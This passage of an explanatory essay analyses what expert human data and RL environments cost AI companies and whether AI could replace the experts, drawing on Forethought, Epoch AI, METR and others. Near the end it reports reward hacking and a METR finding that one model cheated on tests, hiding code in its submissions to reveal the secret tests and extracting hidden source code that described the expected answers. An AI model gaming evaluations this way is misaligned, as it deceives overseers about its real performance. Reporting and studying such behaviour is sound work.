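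On that measure, the claim was already false for Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI estimates, based on Anthropic's projections, that the company's expenses for the year were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for running models. That leaves $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else. Even if all of that had gone to human data, Anthropic would have spent less on it than on research compute.

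The narrower claim could still be true. If OpenAI used a tenth of its $19 billion of research compute for final runs in 2026, those runs would cost $1.9 billion, and its spending on human data might exceed that. But that would be because the final runs are so small compared with the experiments.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the increase in labelling costs to Mercor, which started from almost nothing, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The 88-fold figure can't describe the industry's total sales, because the whole industry would then have been tiny in 2023. That is true even if Scale's 2024 revenue was about $870 million, a Bloomberg figure they quote that is well below Kourabi and Patel's estimate.

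Zhu and Kang's two case studies show how the comparison between labelling and compute costs depends on the length of the task. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute for the RL stage of its M1 model, which used about 140,000 examples. Having people label them at $100 each would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, the compute cost $360, and Zhu and Kang estimate $60,000 for 600 labelled examples. Both projects started from a pre-trained model, and the $100 per example is an assumed price.

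At MiniMax, compute cost less than $4 per example, but long office tasks use much more. If a valuation task costs $1,000 to write and $2,400 in compute over its lifetime, compute is the larger expense, even before counting pre-training or experiments.

### What all the training text would have cost

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimate what it would cost to pay people to write a model's entire training text from scratch. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they find that the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, even at very low wages.

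At 1,000 words an hour, people would need roughly 8 billion hours to write 10 trillion tokens. That would cost about $40 billion at $5 an hour, or $400 billion at $50 an hour.

Companies don't pay this bill, because the text already exists and they mostly use it without paying its writers. Kandpal and Raffel argue that those writers deserve compensation, so they estimate the value of past work, while Zhu and Kang try to measure what companies pay now.

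### How many tasks a billion dollars buys

In 2025, Greenblatt thought a large AI company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on RL environments. That would have been more than $1 billion for OpenAI, which he expected to spend perhaps $30 billion that year. In a post for Redwood Research, he calculated how many environments $1 billion would buy at different prices. The last column below adds the cost of compute for training on them, using Erdil and colleagues' estimate of $2,400 per task and counting each environment as one task.

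| Price of each environment | Number for $1 billion | Compute over their lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million |

At $100 per environment, roughly the cost of an hour of a programmer's time, the company could buy 10 million environments, but training on them all would cost 24 times its data budget. At $10,000 each, it would spend far more on the environments than on the compute. Greenblatt expects people to make many environments in batches, so a company could pay for a lot of work on each batch even at the lower prices.

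Erdil and colleagues, who sell environments, based their figure on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which was what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model in August 2025:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

They assumed that a company would use each task five times, in experiments and full training runs, which brings the compute cost to $2,400 per task. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast. In their experience, attempts then averaged about 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, each use would have cost $96 in compute, or $480 for all five.

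Greenblatt's estimate is lower. He puts each attempt at $0.10 to $1 and the number of attempts at 100 to 1,000, which gives $10 to $1,000 per task. Erdil and colleagues estimate $7.50 per attempt, partly because they assumed longer attempts and partly because they used the price a customer pays, which normally includes a profit. They justify using that price by arguing that when a company uses its chips for training, it can't sell that computing to customers. This is right if customers would have bought it, but a company whose chips sit idle at night loses no sales by training on them then.

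Expensive repairs are harder to justify when each task uses less compute. If a task uses $10 of compute, fixing a grader that wastes half of it would save only $5, so the compute savings alone wouldn't pay for a banker's time.

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that companies would spend a few thousand dollars per task, probably within about a year. In early 2026, Barber and Denain found a lower range of $200 to $2,000 per task, but about half of the forecast period remained.

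### An illustration: every task in the American economy

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists roughly 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations. If an AI company bought 1,000 environments for each task at $1,000 apiece, it would need about 19 million environments, which would cost about $19 billion.

This is only an illustration. Nobody knows whether 1,000 environments are enough to teach a typical task, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

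| Change to the assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | $19 billion |
| 100 environments per task | $1.9 billion |
| $200 per environment | $3.8 billion |
| $2,000 per environment | $38 billion |
| Only a third of the tasks can be done on a computer | $6.3 billion |
| Each listed task covers ten different kinds of work | $190 billion |

The change in the last row may be the most realistic. A single entry about examining samples under a microscope would cover hundreds of laboratories that prepare their slides differently. If skills transferred well between settings, the cost would be lower, since a model that had learned to audit one kind of company might need only a few environments to learn the next.

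The original $19 billion is less than AI companies would pay outside sellers in three years at current rates, and about half of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute. So the cost of expert work alone wouldn't rule out a rough attempt at covering the economy. By Erdil and colleagues' figures, compute would add $9.1 billion each time the tasks are used, or $45.6 billion over five uses.

The cost would also recur, because software and regulations change and a task becomes useless for training once the model nearly always succeeds at it. If a third of the environments needed replacing every year, that would add $6.3 billion a year.

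Programming suggests that 1,000 environments per task may be too few. The average occupation in O*NET has about 21 tasks, so it would get about 21,000 environments. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub for its V3.2 model. That is slightly more than 21,000, yet V3.2 didn't replace programmers. The comparison isn't exact, since software assembled those tasks from existing code and an expert could probably write better ones, but programming was also the occupation that pre-training covered best.

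The work would require a lot of people, but not an impossible number. If two-thirds of the $19 billion went to experts at $100 an hour, it would buy about 127 million hours. At ten hours a week, that is a year's work for roughly 250,000 people, or 280 for each occupation, which would be easy to find in a field like accounting.

### Limits that money doesn't remove

Rarer specialists, such as the petroleum engineer Lord gives as an example, are harder to find. She combines measurements from a well with old records and specialised software to decide what to do next, and very little of this is on the internet. Handshake has to find someone who has done the job, then reconstruct the files and programs she works with. Higher pay can persuade more of these engineers to take part, but it can't quickly increase the number with twenty years' experience.

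In larger professions, the main difficulty is managing experts and checking their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. If that is typical, AI companies already want more good tasks than they can get, and doubling their budgets wouldn't double the supply.

Checking a task is slow because it takes the same kind of skill as writing one. A second banker who solves a valuation without seeing the answer may need nearly as long as the first did. If the two disagree, a third banker, who should be better than either, has to decide who is right. A seller that grows from 100 bankers to 1,000 therefore needs many more senior people to review their work, and those senior people are also the best able to write the hardest tasks.

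In programming, software can do much of the checking, and it rejects most candidate tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5%. The project could run each program before and after the change to see whether the tests passed. Most financial models have no such test, so people have to find the bad tasks themselves or rely on AI reviewers, as Snorkel does for much of its checking.

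Contractors who secretly use AI raise the cost of expert work. If a fifth of a batch of $1,000 tasks is AI-written, each task that a person wrote costs $1,250. More importantly, the AI-written answers leave out what the company wanted to learn, which is what bankers do that models don't. Reviewers may also miss the fake work, since models write fluent explanations. Paying more attracts better experts, but it also makes cheating more profitable.

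Poorly made copies of software cause a similar problem. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to quickly build a buggy copy of a website, and that many environments are useless as a result. A model trained on one may learn to work around faults that the real website doesn't have. Reward hacking also remained a problem in early 2026, although models did it less than they had a year earlier. A more capable model may find weaknesses that earlier ones missed, so older tasks may need repair.

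Companies that own valuable data or software often refuse to share it. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has made it harder to collect material from products such as Gmail. Other companies cooperate when they expect to benefit. Shopify and Stripe have worked with OpenAI on shopping, and Benchling has worked with Anthropic on biology. These partners know their own software better than any outside seller who tries to copy it.

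Security is another reason to refuse. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach. A hospital or a bank has at least as much reason as Meta to be careful with its records.

A reader replying to willdepue argues that higher prices may not solve this, because private knowledge also becomes more valuable to the firm that holds it as it becomes scarce. The reader expects most large firms to forbid AI companies from keeping their data, and says many publishers regret having sold their archives to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. If a bank that values companies better than its rivals sold its knowledge, it would be selling its advantage to every other customer of the model. It could instead pay experts to train a model for its own use. Mercor already lists Citi as a customer, and Foody attributes the faster growth of the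 past six months to companies that have begun testing and training their own models. Such work can improve one bank's model without improving the general models that everyone else uses.

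## Whether AI can take over the experts' part

The shortage of specialists and banks' reluctance to share what they know would matter less if AI models could set their own tasks, write the reference answers and grade the results. A speed-up in sense 3 depends on this, because experts could then start a process that continues without them. Otherwise, AI companies will have to keep going back to the experts.

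Forethought thinks models will be able to take over the experts' part, but that improving the data will be harder for them than it is for companies now. It makes this claim as part of an argument about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, with little new hardware.

### Above the human-quality ceiling

Companies have so far improved their data by using skills people already had. Even in a difficult RL environment, the model often has to recreate a program that human engineers have already built.

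This supply only provides demonstrations up to human quality. To go further, a model would have to produce demonstrations better than any in its training data, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which uses scarce compute. It would also need tasks that go beyond anything people have made, such as writing better software than any that exists.

Forethought admits that the ceiling is vague. If a model polishes a banker's demonstration, for example, it's hard to say when the result stops being the banker's work. Progress can also continue above the ceiling. When a model finds an answer that experts recognise as better than their own, the record of its attempt is already above it. Forethought claims only that data becomes harder to improve beyond that point.

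### How a learner passes its teachers

Many answers are easier to check than to find. It takes some trial and error to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. A model can therefore attempt a hard problem many times and train on the attempts that pass a check. Transformer gives the example of AI writing a large supply of mathematics problems and keeping only those whose answers prove correct. According to *Human all too human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a machine can learn what no person can teach it only if it has the freedom to try new strategies and reliable feedback on whether they worked.

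The feedback has to become more reliable as the tasks get harder. A grader might pass every correct valuation but also 1% of the wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Passed attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

This grader is fine for work that the model gets right half the time, but when the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, most of the answers the grader passes are wrong. Training on those answers would teach the model to make mistakes that graders miss. So a company can't assume that a grader that worked for one generation of models will work on the harder tasks it gives the next generation.

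The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general way for a learner to improve on its teachers, called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving each part to a copy of the model. Together they can answer questions that neither could answer alone. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same answers without the person or the copies. The two steps then repeat with copies of the new model and harder questions. Christiano wanted a safe way to train AI on work that people can't judge directly. Forethought uses the term more loosely, for a model that thinks at length to produce better training examples than it could produce quickly.

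Training a model on the majority answers of its own copies can make it more or less accurate, depending on how accurate it was to begin with. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about company accounts and is right 60% of the time. If five copies answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a new model learns to match the majority perfectly and the process repeats, accuracy rises to 81% and then 95%. But if the first model is right only 40% of the time, the same process lowers its accuracy to 32%, then 19%, then 5%. Voting makes the most common answer more common, whether or not it's correct. Real copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps less than it does in this example.

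In 2018 Christiano and two colleagues tested the full method on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the person. The models learned to solve the problems without anyone giving them the answers to the hard ones, and took only moderately longer to learn than models trained on correct answers. However, the researchers chose problems they already knew how to split into parts, and nobody has a similar method for deciding which research project is worth a year's work.

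### Why Go was a favourable case

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of a program that surpassed human experts through a loop of this kind. The original AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million positions in human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

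AlphaGo Zero used search to amplify its network. Before each move, it explored many possible continuations, which produced a better choice than the network's first guess. The network was then trained to make the better choice straight away, and the next search used the improved network.

DeepMind's ratings show how much the search contributed. After a longer training run of 40 days, the network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, so it would win about 98% of games against the network alone, but only about one in 4,000 against the network with search. A model might likewise produce far better valuations when it can spend hours checking alternatives, and those valuations could train its successor.

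But a program can determine who has won a game of Go without error and with little compute, and company valuation has no such test. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent of its own strength, so the task gets harder as the program improves. People had to supply only the rules and the learning method.

AI takes longer to learn from practice when each round is slow. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, mastered chess in four hours of training. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited in Transformer, point out that self-driving cars have followed a similar path of trial and improvement but have taken decades, because safety and practical problems limit how fast each round can go.

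### Models that set their own tasks

In 2025 several groups tried to bring self-play to language models. A team led from Tsinghua University built Absolute Zero, in which one model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. For example, it might have to predict what a short program will print. The computer runs the program to check the answer. The model gets the highest reward for inventing puzzles that it solves only some of the time. Training this way, without human-written problems, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 24% to 39% on mathematics tests and from 57% to 62% on programming tests.

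People still contributed a great deal. They wrote the text and code the model was pre-trained on, chose the kinds of puzzle, and built the Python software that checked the answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already shown that a model can improve at mathematics without demonstrations, but people had written its problems. Absolute Zero removed the need for human-written problems too, in a field where a computer can check everything.

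R-Zero, another 2025 system, shows what can go wrong without a checker. One copy of a model invented mathematics problems, another tried to solve them, and the system treated the most common answer as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points on mathematics tests. But as the problems got harder, the share of those most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. The danger, as in the voting example above, is that the process stops helping once the model is usually wrong.

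For longer work, models have mostly built tasks from things people had made. In SWE-smith, language models and other software planted bugs in 128 existing programs, producing about 50,000 repair tasks. Each program's own tests could show whether a repair worked. An open model trained on another AI system's successful repairs scored 40% on a standard programming test. The office-work project by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University also depended on experts' descriptions and real files.

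In all these projects, AI did more to multiply human contributions than to replace them. When an expert can describe one piece of work and get hundreds of tasks from it, a company could need fewer experts for the same amount of data. But a model can write 10,000 variants of the garden tool valuation without including the bank's unwritten rule about growth.

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a firm that builds environments for several leading AI companies, still sees expertise as the limit. One of the firm's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions to the model in a document or web page. McIntyre told Transformer that the supply of first-rate specialists in these attacks is limited, and that a company that tries to go too quickly will "just produce slop". His firm sells this expertise, so he benefits when it is scarce, although he does expect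 that the scarcity could change.

### Replacing the graders

Model graders can come close to human ones on some professional work. When OpenAI released GDPval in 2025, it reported that its automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time about which of two pieces of work was better, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This suggests that a company could use the grader for routine comparisons. It doesn't show that the grader could detect when a model's work had become better than the experts', because the grader was tested against the experts' opinions.

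A grader's weaknesses also matter more in training than in testing, because the model gets thousands of chances to find them. Reed cites a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems. If half of a model's accepted solutions are unusable, a rise in its score from 60% to 70% may mean that the share of usable work rose from 30% to 35%. That share may not have risen at all if the model only got better at satisfying the grader.

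Reed objects more generally that automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. He asks how one version of Claude could tell whether it had made the next version better at winning the American presidency if its only test of presidential skill is one it wrote itself.

More capable models can also be better at cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A company that lets such a model write its own environments and graders needs an independent way to check them. Human experts may therefore still be inspecting samples of graded work long after they stop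 writing tasks.

AI research may be easier to grade than most jobs. Forethought points out that an AI company can watch its models do real research, see where they go wrong and build tasks to correct those weaknesses. The models can write the tests and rubrics, and human researchers can help until fairly late in an intelligence explosion. Some of the results are easy to measure, such as whether a new method trains a better model for the same compute.

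Reed replies in Transformer that AI research includes many skills that people learn only through long experience, such as choosing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computer clusters. He suspects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to use the recordings would fail. He expects delays like this to add several years to an AI takeoff.

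### The paradigm tax

Forethought expects another slowdown when AI systems start inventing their own methods. Today's models know the Transformer well because millions of people have written tutorials, answered questions and published code about it. An AI system that invents a replacement will have no such material to learn from. It may therefore be as good as human researchers with inherited methods but worse than them with its own, a disadvantage Forethought calls the paradigm tax.

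Current models learn poorly from a few examples, so adding a write-up of the new method to the next model's training data would not be enough, though it might be all a human researcher needs. The model would need many varied examples of the method in use. AI systems could write them, but that would take a lot of compute, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. Mixtures that keep some human text often work better, but there may be no human text showing a method that no person has used.

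For example, suppose a new network design would halve the cost of training, but the company's AI researchers make 20% less progress each month while they learn to use it. The company will probably adopt the design, but it will progress more slowly than if the AI researchers had understood it from the start. If learning the design would slow them down too much, the company will stay with a worse design that they know well, which also slows progress.

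Forethought thinks companies can remove this tax by improving how models learn, either in training or from documents they read while working. The tax disappears once a model can learn a new idea from as little material as a person needs. One reader of Forethought's essay doubts that an intelligence explosion can bring models to that point. The reader argues that good judgement about which experiments to run has to keep up with a changing field, so AI may need to learn as efficiently as people do before it can accelerate its own research at all.

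### Why Forethought expects a delay

If a shortage of human data slows every step by the same factor, each step can still be quicker than the one before. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without the shortage. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. Forethought argues that the slowdown would be constant like this because human data is equally unavailable for every step above the ceiling. It thinks it unlikely that the shortages would make the explosion take more than twice as long.

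The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | First ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 35 |
| Each step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 12 | 8 | 53 |
| Starts at 1.5 times and grows by 20% a step | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 80 |
| Starts at 1.5 times and grows by 50% a step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 180 |

Progress stops accelerating only in the last row. But if the handicap grows by 20% a step, the first ten steps take 2.3 times as long as they would without it, a longer delay than Forethought expects. Its claim that progress will keep accelerating is therefore safer than its claim about the size of the delay.

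The handicap could grow as models improve, because their work gets harder to check. The table of grading errors shows how quickly a small error rate can spoil the data. Each new method may also build on earlier ones that no person has written about. Human researchers will still be helping during the early steps, so the full handicap might appear only when they can no longer contribute.

It could also shrink, for instance if models learned to master new ideas from a few pages. Forethought mentions another possibility, which would help even more, that data has been getting gradually harder to improve as it approached the ceiling. The present trend would then already include a small extra slowdown every year. Above the ceiling these slowdowns would end, and progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because making data from scratch seems a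 different kind of job from collecting it.

The example also assumes that the steps would get shorter in the first place. That assumption comes from earlier work, including Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which models whether AI's improvements to itself outrun the growing difficulty of finding more. The result depends on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the amount of research it can do rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, each doubling takes

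2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Treating each step in the example as one doubling, an r of 2.4 gives the sequence 12, 8, 5.3. If r is 1.2, the steps take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, so progress accelerates much less. If it is 0.8, they take 12, 14.3 and 17 months, and there is no explosion.

Forethought accepts that r might be only half as high if companies couldn't keep increasing the compute in each training run, because some improvements work well only at larger scales. In a calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, limits on compute cut the returns to research to about a third, below the level needed for acceleration. Forethought treats the problem as a shortage of compute, not data, but the two are harder to separate above the ceiling, where a company has to spend compute to make data. If each generation of data takes more compute to produce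 than the last, the shortage of human data could lower r as well as slow every step.

### What recent progress shows

Forethought suggests testing the size of the ceiling effect by checking whether software progress has slowed in the many areas where companies already use data close to the best that people can make. If it hasn't, the effect is probably small.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is some evidence that the human-quality ceiling is not yet a serious obstacle in programming and mathematics, since one would expect such an obstacle to slow progress there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the study tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR also considered other causes. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises its finding that a large new collection of data might have started the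 acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

However, the measurement is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where models can most easily make their own data. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration.

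According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers also remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants. Staff using the best internal model guessed in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but measured progress only about doubled. Some of that difference may be exaggeration, and some may come from work the models can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The study therefore supports the idea that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped using human experts.

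### Greenblatt's threshold

In a footnote to a September 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to build good environments mostly by itself, with people only making suggestions. Such a model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. He reasoned that human engineers take a few days to build a high-quality new type of environment. He expected models to reach that time horizon in perhaps three years, or around September 2028.

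GPT-5, the leading model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. To reach 24 hours in three years, the horizon would have to double about every six months. Progress on METR's test has been faster than that. Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours by early 2026, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

But Naam argues that models do much worse on real work. When staff at Google and OpenAI gave them tasks, they reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Part of the difference arises because METR's figures are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's 16 minutes could so correspond to as much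 as 160 minutes on METR's scale.

The table shows when the horizon would reach 24 hours from each starting point if it doubled every 4 months, as some forecasters now estimate, or every 7 months, as it did over the longer run.

| Starting point | Growth needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test, early 2026: 4 hours | 6 times | Early 2027 | Autumn 2027 |
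| OpenAI's own tasks, autumn 2026: 16 minutes | 90 times | End of 2028 | Summer 2030 |
| The same tasks at ten times the length: 160 minutes | 9 times | Late 2027 | Summer 2028 |

Greenblatt's guess now looks about a year too late on METR's test, but it may be about right or too early on OpenAI's own tasks. Naam found that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

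The measurements are getting less reliable. METR estimated the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show where it would fail.

Greenblatt's threshold also covers only part of the experts' job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test made up of software tasks. The test is a reasonable guide to whether a model can build a working copy of a spreadsheet program, but it doesn't measure whether the model knows which mistakes in a valuation a senior banker wouldn't overlook.

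## What forecasts assume about human input

The best-known models of AI progress don't separately estimate the contribution of the bankers, doctors and other experts who help train AI. Forecasters usually count it as part of "software progress", together with researchers' discoveries. This is reasonable while both grow at a similar rate. But if AI speeds up the researchers and the supply of expert work can't keep up, the forecast dates may be too early.

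### Where each model puts the experts

In 2023 Tom Davidson estimated how much compute it would take to train general AI, using the human brain as a guide, then worked out how much sooner companies would get there as AI automated more of AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), software progress in his model depends on the share of research tasks that AI has taken over, and on the compute available for experiments and for running the AI researchers. Human experts are not a separate input, so anything they add can appear only as better software. With Davidson's original figures, the model put general AI in 2040. Newer data bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and software have both grown faster than he expected.

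Later models explicitly count data as part of software. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment, better algorithms and higher-quality data both raise software efficiency. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden count every source of progress except extra compute as software, including data, and credit software with half of recent progress. They then simulate progress after AI has automated AI research and compute has stopped growing. Software improves through the AI systems' thinking and a fixed amount of compute for experiments. The simulation doesn't include hiring experts, although experts produced some of the progress it extrapolates.

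The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. It extends the trend, then adjusts it for slower growth in compute and for the help that AI gives researchers. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, writes that the model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In the model, if AI doubles the speed at which researchers find better algorithms, data also improves twice as fast.

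Lifland thinks the data shortage could be better or worse than this assumption implies. He guesses that modelling it would make his dates slightly later, at least if companies can't fully rely on data made by AI. The model gave late 2030 as his median date for an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and he moved it to mid-2032. His two main reasons were the data shortage and the likelihood that the model has faults nobody has noticed.

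### If AI speeds up the researchers but not the experts

A forecast that doesn't account for experts separately can still be accurate for years. METR's trend already includes the effect of hiring more experts, so extending it means assuming that companies will keep getting more useful expert work at about the same rate as before. The forecast will be wrong if that growth doesn't continue, or if something else speeds up and expert work doesn't keep pace.

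For example, software might improve by 10 points a year, with 7 from researchers and 3 from experts such as bankers and doctors. If AI then makes research five times as productive while the same experts work at the same speed, how much faster software improves depends on how far research can make up for the lack of additional expert work.

| How the forecaster treats experts | Points a year |
|---|---|
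| As part of research, so their work also speeds up fivefold | 50 |
| As a separate source of progress, added to research | 38 |
| As an input that research can partly replace | 31 |
| As an input that research can't do without | 10 |

The third figure, 10 × 5^0.7 = 31, comes from the budget-share model with a research weight of 0.7. A forecaster who counts experts as researchers would overstate progress by about a third in the second case and by a factor of five in the last. The last case is extreme, because researchers can find better algorithms without new expert tasks. The error would disappear if AI sped up the writing of expert tasks as much as it sped up research, and the forecast would understate progress if AI sped up task writing more.

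### A model with data in it

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of causes, with data as a separate factor. In one version, data directly affects what AI can do, so a shortage can weaken the loop in which AI improves AI. Another version adds a loop through money, in which more capable AI earns more, the company buys more data, and the data makes AI more capable again.

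To keep the mathematics simple, these forecasts assume that doubling a company's income doubles the rate at which it collects data. This seems too optimistic for expert work, because a company can't quickly find enough senior people to check that work.

Cunningham and colleagues leave data out of the model when they put numbers into it. They conclude that AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. This is because 15% more research makes software about 15% more efficient, which adds about one point to the next model's score. If each point raises research productivity by less than 15%, the acceleration can't sustain itself.

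Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very likely exaggerating, but also that the gain from each point is rising.

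The 15% requirement depends on how fast software improves and what that improvement is attributed to. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so research has a return of 1. The requirement is then 1/(1 × 6.5), or 15%, where 6.5 measures how strongly a model's score responds to more efficient software. The efficiency figure covers only pre-training, to which paid experts have contributed little, so leaving them out probably doesn't distort it much.

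But most expert work goes into post-training. An estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter that includes post-training puts software progress at tenfold a year. If the other figures stay the same, the return to research becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the requirement falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%, so the estimated gain of 9% would already be enough. However, if a third of the tenfold growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from hiring more experts, only the other two-thirds would be due to research. The requirement would then be about 11%, and a gain of 9% would be too small.

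So the experts' share could determine whether this calculation shows a self-sustaining acceleration, but the other inputs are just as uncertain. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and they ask the companies to publish the figures.

They do discuss data as a reason to doubt an acceleration. Better filtering of web text seems to them a one-time gain, while post-training data may be easier to expand and automate. A shortage of data could also limit an acceleration to certain kinds of work. AI might improve rapidly at making algorithms more efficient, which a computer can check, and much more slowly at jobs for which companies have little data. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their figures very loose. They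 say that a lack of data is one of several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them.

### Forethought's forecast by phase

Forethought expects data to matter most before AI matches human researchers at AI research. There is plenty of code to train on, but much less material that shows good research judgement. If skills learned through RL keep transferring poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build tasks for most parts of the job. Forethought thinks this could delay the automation of AI research significantly. It gives no figure for the delay and says it hasn't focused on this period, although companies rely on experts more then than they will later.

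Once AI systems are improving themselves, it predicts smaller delays from the human-quality ceiling and from the effort of learning newly invented methods. It predicts that by the end of that process, AI will probably learn from as little real-world data as people do, or less. The remaining problem would be teaching AI everybody else's job. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job.

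Recording 1,000 people for four months does produce 333 years of experience, but whether that is enough depends on how efficiently AI learns. A banker with ten years' experience has learned from about a thirtieth of that. An AI that needed 1,000 times as much practice as she did would need 10,000 years, or 30,000 bankers recorded for four months. It might be possible to record that many accountants, but not that many petroleum engineers with a rare speciality.

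Four months of recordings would also cover only part of many jobs. Recordings made from September to December would not show anyone preparing the garden tool company for its spring sales. They might show a banker recommending a takeover, but not whether it turned out well. Recording for a year would fill some of these gaps but slow the whole plan.

Getting permission could be harder still. Forethought's figure applies "if the whole world worked together". Covering the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET would take 900,000 people, and paying each $10,000 would cost $9 billion, not much more than AI companies already spend on expert data in a year. But the workers' employers would also have to agree, and Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses now promise never to train on customers' data.

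Forethought gives two replies. First, an AI company could pay a firm more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares, because the knowledge would be worth more across the whole economy. Second, a firm could have an AI trained on its data for its exclusive use, so it would benefit without its rivals learning anything. Forethought finds the second reply more convincing.

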